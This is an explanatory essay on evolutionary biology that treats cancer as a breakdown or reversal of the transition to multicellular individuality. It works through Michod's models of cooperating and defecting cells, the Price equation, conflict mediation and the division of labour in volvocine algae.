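# Cancer as a reversal of the evolutionary transition to multicellular individuality

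## How groups of cells became organisms

Every animal descends from single cells that once lived and reproduced on their own. Dividing cells began to stay together, and eventually the group grew, reproduced and died as a whole. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality, a change in which units that once reproduced alone become parts of a larger reproducing unit. Cancer, in which some cells of a body multiply at the expense of the rest, looks like this transition in reverse. Biologists have often described it that way, though they have not all meant the same thing.

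An individual, in the evolutionary sense, is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on differences in fitness (expected long-term reproductive success), so that natural selection can act on it. A rabbit meets this definition, and the cells inside it come close. When a cell divides, it copies its genome with occasional errors. Its daughter cells inherit these errors, some of which change how fast a cell divides or how long it survives. As Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multicellularity in animals*, animals are both organisms and colonies of cells.

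Michod (1997), in *Cooperation and Conflict in the Evolution of Individuality*, quantified the danger. In one version of his model, a fertilized egg goes through forty rounds of division, enough for about a trillion cells, while mutation turns some cooperating cells into defecting cells. Defecting cells, which many authors call "cheaters", contribute less to the organism and replicate more as a result. If they divide 10 percent faster, then by Michod's formula one that arises at the first division goes through 42.9 further divisions while an unmutated sister goes through 39, and so leaves about fifteen times as many descendants. This raises the question of why selection among cells does not destroy every large organism.

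### The major-transitions framework

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) that other evolutionary transitions pose the same puzzle as the origin of bodies. Genes that once replicated separately came together in chromosomes. Bacteria began living inside other cells, and their descendants became mitochondria, which can now reproduce only there. Solitary insects gave rise to colonies in which most members never breed. In each case, entities that could once replicate independently could afterwards replicate only as part of something larger, but they kept some power to disrupt the whole. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry gave cancer as an example of such disruption.

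Their list also included sex, language and the genetic code, because each changed how heritable information is passed on. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) narrowed it to changes that produce a new kind of individual, and set two conditions. The parts must depend on one another, so that none can replicate outside the group. Conflict within the group must also be slight enough that biologists can treat the group as a single unit maximizing its own fitness.

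Some living species meet only one of the two conditions. Social aphids have almost no internal conflict, but the breeders can still reproduce without their soldiers. In *Melipona* bees, the queen and workers do need each other, but between 5 and 14 percent of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. Under this scheme, human societies meet neither condition. Honeybee and leaf-cutter ant colonies meet both, as do animals and plants considered as groups of cells.

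West and colleagues grant that mutations in body cells still cause conflict in animals and plants. They count this conflict as negligible if there is so little of it that its effects on the group can be ignored. Cancer therefore does not count against the individuality of animals in general, though the second condition plainly fails in a particular patient.

Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, defines a transition by selection instead of dependence, as a change in the hierarchical level at which natural selection operates on a population. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but they can give different results for a reversal, because selection might drop to the level of cells while the cells still cannot live without the organism.

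### Forming a group and becoming an individual

Forming a group is the easy step in the evolution of multicellular organisms. Cells in groups can escape predators, make better use of the substances they secrete, or build stalks that help their spores disperse. Howe and colleagues count at least 25 independent origins of multicellularity, but most of these lineages form only loose, optional groups whose members can still live and reproduce alone. Obligate multicellularity with several types of sterile cell is much rarer. It is found in animals, plants, fungi, red algae, brown algae, and perhaps a few ciliates and cyanobacteria.

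The transition to multicellular individuality can stall partway. The slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum* has kept cooperating without ever becoming obligately multicellular. Its cells live singly until conditions turn harsh, then crawl together and build a fruiting body, in which some cells form a sterile stalk and others become spores. The cells that gather are close kin but not a perfect clone, and variants that put more than their share of cells into the spores can spread.

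West and colleagues distinguish the formation of a cooperative group from its transformation into a new individual. Transformation involves division of labor, signals that coordinate the parts, and specialization so extreme that the parts can no longer function alone. The volvocine green algae show an early stage of this transformation. A volvocine cell cannot swim and reproduce at the same time for long. In *Gonium*, every cell alternates between the two, which limits the size of the colony. In the larger *Volvox*, some cells swim and others reproduce.

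Researchers disagree about how much conflict shaped this history. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) argues that conflict remains central to understanding the transitions, while the evolutionary biologist Jacobus Boomsma gives it a minimal role in their origins. Both think that the first multicellular bodies were clones of a few cells that had divided only a few times, so harmful mutations were negligibly rare and there was no conflict to resolve. In their view, mutations in the body's cells, and with them cancer, became a serious risk only as bodies grew larger. If they are right, the body's controls on cancer evolved after multicellularity and did not give rise to it, so a tumor that escapes those controls is not necessarily reversing the steps by which animals arose.

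### Germline, soma and relatedness

The split between swimming and reproducing cells in *Volvox* has a counterpart in most animals. The germline consists of the cells whose descendants can become eggs or sperm. The soma is all the other cells, which die with the body. A liver cell may leave many descendants, but none of them will outlive the animal. In evolutionary terms it is an altruist: it gives up offspring of its own and helps the germline to reproduce. (Altruism in this sense involves no motives, only costs and benefits to fitness.)

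The usual explanation of altruism is kin selection, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton condensed into a rule. Selection favors a gene for altruism when

*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the fitness the altruist loses, *B* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is the probability, relative to the population average, that two units share a gene at the locus (the position in the genome) that controls the trait. Between full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between cells that descend from the same fertilized egg *r* is 1, and selection favors any sacrifice that gains the other cells more than it costs the altruist. Most animals restore this condition every generation by starting again from one cell.

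Satisfying Hamilton's rule is enough for cooperation to evolve but not for a new individual to form. West and colleagues maintain that a bigger benefit cannot make up for lower relatedness in this transition. Two partners with a relatedness of 0.5 may both gain by cooperating and still differ over how much each should contribute, so conflict remains. Even in natural *Dictyostelium* fruiting bodies, where relatedness among cells averages 0.98, the remaining 0.02 leaves room for selfish variants.

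Relatedness at the locus that controls the trait matters for cancer because a new mutation is at first carried by only one cell in the body. At that locus, as Howe and colleagues note, *r* is 0. If the mutation makes the cell divide faster, it can spread even though billions of other DNA letters are the same in neighboring cells. High relatedness therefore explains why an ordinary liver cell is sterile, but it doesn't protect the body against a new mutation. The same thing happens among *Pseudomonas* bacteria in chronic lung infections, where mutants that stop secreting iron-gathering molecules spread rapidly by using those of their neighbors.

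### Selection at two levels

Evolutionary biologists often describe selection on cells and selection on organisms together with an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. Michod's version, for cells within organisms, is

Δ*q* = cov(*W*, *q*) + E(Δ*q* within organisms)

On the right, *q* is the frequency of a gene for cooperation in the egg an organism grows from, and *W* is that organism's relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the population average. On the left, Δ*q* is the change in the gene's frequency across the population in one generation.

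The covariance measures how strongly starting with more of the gene is associated with leaving more offspring. This is selection between organisms, and it is positive when cooperating cells make a better body. The other term, E, is the average change in the gene's frequency inside organisms, between the egg and the next generation's eggs and sperm. The average is weighted by each organism's fitness because a change inside a prolific organism affects more offspring. Mutation and the faster division of defecting cells make E negative.

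The two terms can have opposite signs, as a small example shows. Suppose that organisms carry one copy of each gene, and that half of them grow from a cooperating egg (*q* = 1) and half from a defecting egg (*q* = 0). The average frequency is 0.5. Organisms from cooperating eggs leave six offspring each and the others leave four, so their relative fitnesses (*W*) are 1.2 and 0.8. The covariance is the average of *W* times *q* (0.6) minus the product of their averages (0.5), which is +0.1.

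If defecting mutants multiply inside the cooperating organisms until they supply a tenth of the reproductive cells, the internal change in those organisms is −0.1. The other organisms have no cooperation to lose, so their change is 0. Weighted by fitness, the average is (1.2 × −0.1 + 0.8 × 0) / 2, or −0.06. Adding the +0.10 from selection between organisms gives a total of +0.04, so cooperation rises from 0.50 to 0.54. If the mutants supplied a fifth instead, the average would be −0.12 and cooperation would fall to 0.48, even though the cooperating organisms would still have 50% more offspring than the others. In this example, cooperation falls whenever the mutants supply more than a sixth of the reproductive cells.

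Price's equation predicts nothing by itself, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison but replies that someone learning the game does need to know what counts as winning. In the equation's terms, whatever keeps cooperation going must raise the first term or bring the second closer to zero. Biologists call any feature that does either conflict mediation. In 1987, the biologist Leo Buss proposed one candidate, setting the germline apart.

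The ledger's second term counts only changes that reach the next generation. Michod's model organism had no germline, so any of its cells could contribute. In an animal with a separate germline, a tumor can take over a lung without changing the second term. The harm appears in the first term, because the host dies or has fewer young. This harm is not trivial even in humans, who mostly get cancer in old age. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025) cites United States figures for 2017 to 2019 in which 5.9 percent of women and 3.5 percent of men developed cancer before the age of 50. Selection also occurs among the lung cells, but it happens inside one body, and describing it requires a separate equation with cells as the units.

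### What a cancer cell does

The common medical definition of cancer, from the US National Cancer Institute, is a disease in which some of the body's cells grow uncontrollably and spread. Brown, Amend and colleagues, in *Updating the Definition of Cancer*, object that this describes what cancer does but leaves out that the cancer cell has become something that evolves.

The biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg drew up the best-known list of ways cancer cells differ from normal cells. The review *Chaperone-mediated autophagy as a regulator of hallmarks of cancer* gives the six original items. Cancer cells sustain the signals that drive division, evade the signals that halt it, resist cell death, are able to divide without limit, induce new blood vessels to grow, and invade other tissues and seed distant tumors. Later versions added changes in how the cells use energy and their escape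 from the immune system.

Cells acquire these abilities step by step, and Laplane and colleagues treat the steps as natural selection among cells. The order can matter because, while the gene *TP53* works, many mutations cause the cell that carries them to destroy itself. Once a mutation has disabled *TP53*, massive damage to the genome can follow without triggering self-destruction.

### Three senses of reversal

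The claim that cancer reverses the transition to multicellular life can mean three things, and the main views of cancer differ on which of them occurs.

The most modest claim is that restraints on cells fail. *Cancer across the tree of life* describes cancer this way, as a breakdown of multicellular cooperation in which cells gain at the organism's expense. This claim doesn't require cells to return to an ancestral state or form a new organism. Of the two conditions that West and colleagues set, only the absence of serious conflict no longer holds. The tumor's cells still depend on the body's blood supply and die when the body dies.

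The atavistic theory of cancer makes a further, historical claim, that ancient cell programs return. An atavism is the reappearance of an ancestral trait whose genetic basis survived in a suppressed state. On this theory, a tumor is a local regression from the stable animal body to the kind of loose cell colony that came before it. *Stepping From Modeling Cancer Plasticity to the Philosophy of Cancer* traces the theory back to at least 1996 and credits Paul Davies, Charles Lineweaver and Mark Vincent with popularizing it in 2011. The theory is about where a tumor's behavior comes from, so it could be false even if cells escaped every restraint on them.

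The remaining sense is independence, in which a lineage of cells becomes an evolving unit in its own right. This has happened in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, which have cancers that pass from one animal to another. Howe and colleagues report that these cancers show adaptations for avoiding the host's defenses. The cells still need hosts, but only as parasites do. West and colleagues make the same allowance for lions, which need zebras for food but are not part of them.

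An ordinary tumor does not come close to this, because its lineage ends with the patient. Laplane and colleagues nonetheless suggest that a "reversal of a major transition" may take place inside a single patient. Many tissues consist of small gland-like units that can divide and die, and some tumors keep that structure while others lose it. They argue that when a tumor loses it, selection shifts from the units to single cells. That shift could count as a reversal under Clarke's definition, which depends on the level at which selection operates, but not under the definition West and colleagues use, because the cells still cannot replicate outside the body.

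## Cancer as failed suppression of selfish cells

Cells in a tumor have escaped restraints that the body normally puts on them. One influential theory holds that these restraints made the body possible by controlling conflict among its cells, and that cancer is a local breakdown of that control. The biologist Leo Buss proposed the general version of this theory in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987).

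### Buss and the conflict among cell lineages

Evolutionary biologists had usually taken the individual organism for granted as the unit of selection. Buss objected that individuals themselves had to evolve. When cells first lived in groups, a mutation could give one cell lineage a better chance than its neighbors of founding the next group. Buss proposed that some lineages gained an advantage by forcing others into specialized roles from which they could not return to reproduction. On this account, modern embryos develop in an orderly way through processes that began as competition between cell lineages.

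Buss attributed three differences between animals and plants to different outcomes of the same conflict. Animals often die of cancer, seldom reproduce from pieces of their bodies, and usually set their germline apart from the soma. Plants seldom die of cancer, often reproduce from pieces, and almost never set a germline apart.

In the book, Buss argued from examples, without a mathematical model, so he left open how much conflict there could have been. The cells of an embryo all descend from one egg, so they can differ genetically only through new mutations. His slime mold example does not help much here, because a defecting slime mold strain can exploit unrelated cells, and an embryo contains none. The theory holds only if ordinary mutation produces enough defecting cells within one lifetime to matter for the organism.

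### One generation in Michod's model

Ten years after Buss's book, Michod built a mathematical model of a single gene with two versions, one that makes cells cooperate and one that makes them defect. In the simplest case, the organisms are haploid, so each cell carries one copy of the gene.

1. The organism starts as a single cell, the zygote, which carries either the cooperating or the defecting version.
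2. The zygote and its descendants divide for a fixed time. Cooperating cells get through *t* divisions in that time, so a cooperating zygote produces about 2ᵗ cells.
3. At each division, a cooperating cell has a small probability *m* of mutating into a defecting cell. Defecting cells never mutate back.
4. Defecting cells divide *b* times as fast as cooperating cells. A mutant that arises at division *x* therefore goes through *b*(*t* − *x*) further divisions, while a cooperating cell goes through *t* − *x*.
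5. The adult releases reproductive cells, and their number is its fitness. Each cell in the adult adds one unit to this number, and each cooperating cell adds a further *β* units. Among adults of the same size, fitness therefore falls in a straight line as the frequency of defecting cells rises.
6. The reproductive cells carry the two versions of the gene in the same proportions as the adult's body, and each one starts a new organism.

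The number of defecting cells in an adult that began as a cooperator follows from steps 2 to 4. For each division that a cooperating cell completes, a mutant lineage outgrows it by a factor *g* = 2ᵇ⁻¹, which is about 1.07 when *b* is 1.1. Mutants that arise early enjoy this advantage many times over, and those that arise at the last division not at all. Adding up the mutants from every division gives

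defecting cells / cooperating cells ≈ *m* (*g*ᵗ − 1) / (*g* − 1)

When *b* is 1, mutants have no advantage and the ratio is simply *m* times *t*. With one mutation per million divisions, the formula gives these shares of defecting cells in the adult:

| Divisions (*t*) | Cells in the adult | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.1 | *b* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about a million | 0.002% | 0.004% | 0.03% |
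| 30 | about a billion | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 40 | about a trillion | 0.004% | 0.02% | 1.7% |

Doubling the mutation rate roughly doubles every number in the table. The replication advantage has a much stronger effect because it compounds. In an organism of a trillion cells, raising the advantage from 10 to 30 percent multiplies the share of defecting cells by more than eighty. An advantage of 30 percent is plausible, since Michod cites differences of that size among cells in some plants.

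These percentages pool the cells of many organisms, which hides how much the outcome varies between them. In the case in the bottom right corner, about one organism in a thousand has a mutant that arises within the first nine divisions and leaves more descendants than all the cooperating cells together. In a typical organism, the first mutant appears only around the nineteenth division, and defecting cells end up as a few hundredths of one percent of the body. Michod's equations track averages, and he planned simulations that would include chance. With chance included, the model looks more like cancer than the averages suggest, because defecting cells become the majority in a few bodies and stay rare in the rest.

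### Why cooperation can stay low

Every organism in the model starts from one cell, so relatedness among its cells starts at 1. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry argued that this high relatedness makes organisms possible, but Michod found that it is sometimes not enough.

In one case Michod studied, defecting cells have a 5 percent advantage in replication, *β* is 2, and there is one mutation per ten thousand divisions. Over many generations, mutation inside organisms and selection between them come into balance. For haploid organisms that go through 20 divisions, his equations then put the cooperating version in 99 percent of zygotes. The figure falls to 91 percent at 30 divisions and 76 percent at 31, and cooperation disappears at 32. Michod describes this as an almost steplike drop at a size of about a billion cells.

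Cooperation declines more gradually with body size in diploid organisms, whose cells carry two copies of each gene. Michod assumed at first that a cell with one copy of each version of a gene has intermediate growth and cooperation. Under that assumption, cooperation starts to fall at about a million cells and drops below 50 percent past a billion, but some remains in bodies of up to about a trillion cells. He questioned whether groups with so little cooperation could exist as organisms.

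Most of this decline comes from competition with organisms that defect throughout, rather than from conflict inside bodies. In the haploid example, just before cooperation disappears, an organism that began as a cooperator contains only about half a percent of defecting cells. Adults in the model have no fixed size, so an organism made entirely of fast-dividing cells grows larger and releases more reproductive cells. It ends up with *g*ᵗ times as many cells as a cooperating organism, while each cell of the cooperating organism is worth three times as much (1 + *β*). The two do equally well when *g*ᵗ equals 3, at 31.7 divisions. The mutation rate does not appear in this calculation, and the drop would come at nearly the same size if no cell ever mutated.

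The same explanation works for diploids. An organism with one copy of each version gets half the benefit of cooperation but grows larger than a full cooperator. Beyond about 23 divisions, the extra size outweighs the lost benefit, so selection keeps both versions in the population. Even with no mutation, the cooperating version would settle at around 60 percent in sexual organisms with 30 divisions and below half in those with 32. Michod's own results fit this explanation, since he found that raising the mutation rate from one in a million to one in a thousand had little effect on the level of cooperation.

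So the finding supports the conflict theory less than it first appears to. Colonies with more defecting cells would be fitter, all else equal, even if their cells never interacted, because defecting cells would multiply faster in any setting. Michod (2022), in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, recognizes this effect and calls it "global individual selection".

Fixing the size of the adult removes this advantage. Defecting cells would still make up more than their share of a body's reproductive cells, but an organism made entirely of them would no longer be bigger than its rivals. In the haploid example with 32 divisions, giving all adults the same number of cells, without changing the mix of cells, raises cooperation from zero to about 99 percent. Michod suggested that a fixed adult size could be an adaptation that protects the organism from its own cells.

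Sex has a smaller effect. In a one-gene model, it makes no difference in haploids. In diploids, it matters when organisms with one copy of each version of the gene are the fittest. If these organisms reproduce asexually, they pass on both versions together and can take over the population, which keeps the cooperating version at about half of the gene's copies. Sexual reproduction separates the two versions, and a quarter of the offspring of two such parents receive two cooperating copies. Michod found that sexual populations usually keep more cooperation than asexual ones and undergo less genetic change within each body.

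The diploid results also depend on the assumption that mixed cells are intermediate. Most harmful mutations are recessive or nearly so, so one working copy of the gene is enough to mask them. When Michod made defection fully recessive, cooperation in sexual diploids improved, but they could no longer grow larger than haploids before cooperation disappeared.

### Conflict mediation

If high relatedness does not guarantee cooperation, something else has to limit the gains from defection. Features that do this are forms of conflict mediation. Michod and Nedelcu (2003), in *On the Reorganization of Fitness During Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, apply the idea to genes and mitochondria as well as to the cells of a body. A chromosome mediates conflict among genes because genes on the same chromosome share its fate. Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent is thought to prevent conflict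 between the mitochondria of two different cells.

Conflict mediators in a body change one or more of the quantities in Michod's model. Policing (actively detecting, restraining or removing defecting cells) lowers *b*, the advantage of defecting, but uses the organism's time and energy. Programmed cell death reduces the survival and replication of mutants. Setting a germline apart can reduce the number of divisions and the mutation rate in the cells that lead to the next generation. A fixed adult size limits what defecting cells gain by growing faster. Starting from one cell stops an organism from inheriting its parent's mixture of cell types.

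Michod explains the evolution of such features by adding a second gene to the model. At first, the population contains both cooperating and defecting organisms. Mutation constantly turns cooperators into defectors, so cooperators can persist only if they leave more offspring. Then a new version of the second gene appears that alters development so that cooperating cells don't decline relative to defecting ones. Organisms that carry it pass on cooperation more faithfully, so it tends to be inherited with the fitter version of the first gene. Under suitable conditions, it spreads through the population.

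Michod calls the population before this change a set of "proto-organisms" and reserves the term individual organism for what comes after. *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity*, which he published with D. Roze in 2001, makes the same distinction. According to the paper, a group of cells needs adaptations that regulate conflict within it, as well as cooperation and common descent, to be an organism. This claim is central to the conflict theory, and it makes cancer important to the theory because a tumor evades the features that are supposed to make the body an individual.

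Clarke objected that Michod's models assume a germline or a policing system already exists, when these are part of what makes something a higher-level individual and so part of what the models must explain. Michod replies that the conflict-mediating version of the second gene is absent at the start and arises later by mutation. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr raised a related objection, that the model assumes groups can already produce offspring groups. Michod answers that early groups differed in productivity simply because they contained different mixtures of cells, and that true group reproduction came later.

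His reply to Clarke is convincing for the feature each model adds. The critics have a point on the second objection, because the model starts with a regular cycle in which cells leave one group and found the next. The model can explain how such groups came to control conflict, but it doesn't explain how the cycle arose.

### Which mutations count as cancer

Selection among cells can help or harm the organism. Michod sorts mutations by their effect on the cell and on the organism. A mutation that helps both will spread. One that harms both will disappear as healthy cells replace damaged ones, so competition among cells benefits the organism. A mutation can also harm the cell while helping the organism, as altruism does. Conflict comes from mutations that help the cell but harm the organism, and Michod's leading example is malignant cancer.

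Cell competition may benefit the organism considerably. In the 1997 article, Michod noted that the cells that form blood and line the intestine divide throughout life and do not appear to age, while cells in the brain and muscles stop dividing and do age. He suggested that selection among dividing cells might protect a tissue against aging. If so, suppressing all competition among its cells would harm an organism. The settlement that the theory describes would have to allow competition that removes damage while blocking competition that leads to tumors.

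A change in cell behavior that counts as defection in one environment can be an improvement in another, as in the alga *Volvox carteri*. Michod and Nedelcu describe mutants whose swimming cells start out normally, then grow, lose their flagella and turn into reproductive cells, leaving the colony unable to swim toward light. The mutation arises fairly often, yet biologists have not found established populations of the mutants in nature. In laboratory conditions where swimming matters little, however, the mutants are fitter than normal colonies.

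### The assumptions behind the model

In the model, a single gene determines whether a cell cooperates, and defecting cells become common only at mutation rates several orders of magnitude higher than those of modern organisms. Michod responds that many genes help to keep a cell cooperative, and that low mutation rates at many of them should have much the same effect as a high rate at one. A thousand such genes, each mutating once in a million divisions, would give a combined rate of one in a thousand. If defecting cells had a 10 percent advantage, they would make up about 18 percent of the body after 40 divisions. But this calculation assumes that one mutation in any of the genes confers the whole advantage, whereas cancer cells generally acquire their abilities in several steps.

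Michod also argues that early organisms probably had higher mutation rates than modern ones. Low rates may have evolved as a form of conflict mediation, in which case estimates based on modern rates would underestimate the danger that selfish cells originally posed. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test because those early conditions no longer exist.

The assumption that cells never mutate back to cooperation is much less of a problem, since allowing rare back mutations would change the figures only slightly. Michod chose it as the worst case for cooperation, reasoning that random mutations break a complex trait far more easily than they restore one.

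The model's omission of cell death is more serious. When cells die, a body needs more divisions to reach or keep a given size, which gives defecting cells more time to multiply. Michod cites an estimate of about 400 divisions between a human zygote and an average sperm cell, compared with about 20 between a zygote and an egg. If *t* is 400 and *b* is 1.1, the formula gives about fifteen million defecting cells for every cooperating one. No real tissue could last with that ratio. One could respond that the model is unrealistic because no mutant keeps a constant advantage through hundreds of divisions. A defender of the conflict theory could reply that long-lived bodies need restraints to prevent exactly this outcome, including programmed death that targets defecting cells. Both responses are reasonable, and the model cannot be used to decide between them because it includes neither crowding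 nor selective cell death.

The model's main limitation is that it lacks a separate germline. Michod considered its open-ended growth most applicable to plants and to invertebrates that reproduce by cloning, but he also observed that malignant cancer is rarely a problem in plants, whose cells have walls and cannot move around easily. The model fits animals with a separate germline less well. It describes what their ancestors may have faced, but it has little direct bearing on a patient's tumor, which normally leaves no descendants in the next generation.

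### Cancer as the central problem of multicellular life

In *The Self-ish Cell*, a report on a 2011 conference about evolution and cancer, Aktipis and Maley call cancer the central problem that cells had to overcome in the transition to multicellularity. They add that suppressing it remained a major force in animal evolution as bodies became larger and lives longer. Athena Aktipis had come to the subject from computer models of cooperation, originally with human societies in mind. She recalls in Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* that cheaters in such models generally beat cooperators unless something like kinship or reciprocity holds them back, and that the behavior of cancer cells looked to her like the same breakdown of cooperation.

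The second half of the claim, about larger and longer-lived animals, is easier to defend than the first. With one mutation per million divisions, only about one in 16,000 organisms of 32 cells would contain a mutant cell. Even if early mutation rates were a hundred times higher, more than 99 percent would have none. Michod himself concluded that large, well-integrated organisms probably evolved from small ones whose cells already worked together smoothly. Bourke and Boomsma likewise hold that the first multicellular bodies had little conflict to resolve. Cancer seems to have been more of an obstacle to animals becoming large than to the first cell groups forming.

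*Cancer across the tree of life*, by Aktipis, Maley and others, surveys living species from at least seven lineages in which complex multicellularity evolved separately. It divides cellular cooperation into five parts: limiting cell division, dying when appropriate, dividing labor, distributing resources and maintaining the surrounding environment. Cancer can involve a failure of any of these. The survey found failures in the division of labor, such as disorganized masses of unspecialized cells, in every form of multicellularity examined. This supports the view that cancer is a breakdown of cooperation, which predicts that cancer, in this broad sense, should occur wherever cells cooperate.

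Much depends on how broad that sense is, though. The survey counts many abnormal growths that do not invade other tissues, and it often infers cheating from their appearance. For example, 7 of 95 brittle stars collected near Plymouth, England, had dark lesions with signs of rapid cell division, which the survey treats as evidence of cheating. But the survey's definition requires a cheating cell to gain fitness by breaking the shared rules, and rapid division in a preserved specimen does not show that one lineage was outcompeting others. A fault in development could also produce a disordered lump.

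Selection inside tumors is better established. By 1997, Michod could cite numerous studies documenting mutation and selection among cells as human cancers develop. Aktipis and Maley describe tumors as varied populations in which some cells consume resources faster, divide more often or move more readily than others. They also report that Robert Gatenby kept mice with an aggressive human ovarian cancer alive indefinitely by adjusting treatment to hold the tumors at a steady size rather than trying to eliminate them. They suggest that the lower doses may have favored less aggressive cells.

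Even in an advanced tumor, some selfish cells help their neighbors. They release substances that promote growth or attract blood vessels, which benefits nearby cancer cells as well as the cells that use resources to make them. Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023) treat this as a separate puzzle in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*. A cell that has stopped cooperating with the body can still belong to a group whose members benefit one another, and cells in that group that contribute even less can exploit it.

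## How fitness moves from the cell to the organism

Controlling selfish cells keeps a group together, but it doesn't make the group an individual. A cluster of identical, cooperative cells could still break up, and each cell could go on living alone. Michod proposed that a group becomes an individual when cooperation lowers the fitness of its cells and raises the fitness of the group, which he calls the export of fitness. If he is right, a cancer cell might be taking back fitness that its ancestors gave up.

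The idea that fitness moves from the cell to the organism grew out of Michod's models of cooperating and defecting cells. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, recall that when a gene that limits conflict spreads in those models, cells on average replicate more slowly inside the body and groups become fitter. But a body with fewer fast-dividing mutants will have a lower average rate of division anyway, and the slower replication does not explain why cells would lose the ability to live alone. Michod turned to the division of labor to explain that loss.

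### The covariance effect

*The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Michod, 2006) models selection only between groups, with no defecting cells. Each cell has a viability *v*, its contribution to survival, and a fecundity *b*, its contribution to reproduction. A cell living alone must both survive and reproduce, so its fitness is the product *w* = *vb*.

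A group also has to survive and reproduce. Its fitness is *W* = *VB*, where *V* is the average of its cells' viabilities and *B* is the average of their fecundities. Michod averages before multiplying because cells pool their efforts before the group reproduces. In a swimming colony of algae, for example, all the cells help move the colony by beating their flagella.

The covariance of *v* and *b* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of *vb* is the mean cell fitness, *w̄*, so Cov(*v*, *b*) = *w̄* − *VB*. Rearranging gives

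*W* = *VB* = *w̄* − Cov(*v*, *b*)

If cells that contribute more to survival contribute less to reproduction, the covariance between the two contributions is negative and the group is fitter than its average cell. Michod calls this the covariance effect.

In a group of two cells, one cell only helps the group survive (*v* = 1, *b* = 0) and the other only reproduces (*v* = 0, *b* = 1). Alone, each has a fitness of 0. Together they have *V* = 0.5 and *B* = 0.5, so the group's fitness is 0.25. The covariance of *v* and *b* is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and subtracting it from the mean cell fitness of 0 also gives the group's fitness of 0.25.

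Two unspecialized cells with *v* = *b* = 0.5 also form a group with a fitness of 0.25, with a mean cell fitness of 0.25 and a covariance of 0. Like Price's equation, this one is true by definition, and it doesn't show that specialists do better than generalists.

### Why the trade-off must be convex

Whether specialization is advantageous depends on how much survival a cell loses as it puts more into reproduction. If the trade-off is convex, survival falls steeply at first and then more slowly as investment in reproduction increases. If it is concave, survival falls slowly at first and then more steeply.

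Michod's example of a convex trade-off is *v* = e^(−4*b*). A lone cell's fitness is then *b*e^(−4*b*), which peaks where 1 − 4*b* = 0, at *b* = 0.25. At that point, its viability is about 0.37 and its fitness about 0.092. A group made entirely of such cells has the same fitness.

Now let one cell in a pair stop reproducing (*b* = 0) while the other doubles its effort (*b* = 0.5). Average fecundity is still 0.25, but average viability rises from 0.37 to 0.57, because the first cell gains more survival than the second one loses. Group fitness rises to 0.14. If half the cells specialize completely in survival (*b* = 0) and half in reproduction (*b* = 1), *V* is 0.51, *B* is 0.5 and group fitness is about 0.25. Repeating the calculation for other trade-offs shows how much depends on the shape of the curve:

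| Trade-off | Shape | Best group of identical cells | Half-and-half group of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 1 − *b*² | concave | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| *v* = 1 − *b* | linear | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *v* = e^(−4*b*) | convex | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Michod describes the lone cell's 0.092 as about half of what groups can obtain by specializing, but his equations give a group split evenly between the two specialists nearly 2.8 times that value. His description better fits his simulation, in which he sorted 10,000 cells at random into groups of six every generation. If the two specialists were equally common, one group in 32 would contain only one type, many others would be unbalanced, and the average across groups would be about 0.21.

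The cells in that simulation began with every level of reproductive effort and had split into two pure types after 100 generations. Michod regards both types as altruists, because specializing lowers the cell's fitness and benefits the group. Calling a reproductive cell an altruist is odd, because its descendants make up the whole next generation. The description makes sense only if "cell fitness" means how well the cell would survive and reproduce by itself, and much of the later dispute depends on this definition.

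Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat (2022), in *Group Transformation*, point out that the averaging step also ignores where cells sit within a group. In filaments of the cyanobacterium *Anabaena*, the cells that fix nitrogen are spaced 10 to 15 cells apart, which keeps all their neighbors supplied with nitrogen. A filament with the same number of nitrogen-fixing cells bunched at one end would have the same averages but would presumably do much worse.

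### From *Chlamydomonas* to *Volvox*

Michod had a particular group of organisms in mind, the volvocine green algae. Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod (2023), in *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity*, use them as a model for how survival and reproduction came to be the work of different cells. Living species range from single cells to colonies of thousands:

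| Genus | Cells | Division of labor |
|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1 | none |
| *Tetrabaena* | 4 | none |
| *Gonium* | 8–16 | none |
| *Eudorina* | 16–64 | none under standard conditions |
| *Pleodorina* | 32–128 | some cells are sterile swimmers |
| *Volvox* | hundreds to thousands | sterile swimmers and separate reproductive cells |

Relatedness doesn't explain this pattern. In *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life*, Michod (2007) stresses that the small colonies, like the large ones, are clones of a single cell. He attributes the difference to the rising cost of reproduction in larger colonies.

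Part of that burden comes from the conflict between swimming and dividing. These algae are denser than water and sink unless they beat their flagella, the whip-like threads they swim with. The structures that anchor the flagella also help the cell divide, but the rigid cell wall prevents them from doing both at once. A flagellum can keep beating without its anchor for up to five divisions, which is enough to make 32 cells. In larger colonies, if all the cells reproduced together, they would stop swimming before they finished dividing.

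The other part is the weight of the reproductive cells. In most volvocine species, a reproductive cell first grows and then divides many times in quick succession. To divide *d* times, it must start out at least 2ᵈ times as large as its daughters. In *Volvox carteri*, it reaches about a thousand times the volume of a swimming cell, and the colony has to carry it while swimming.

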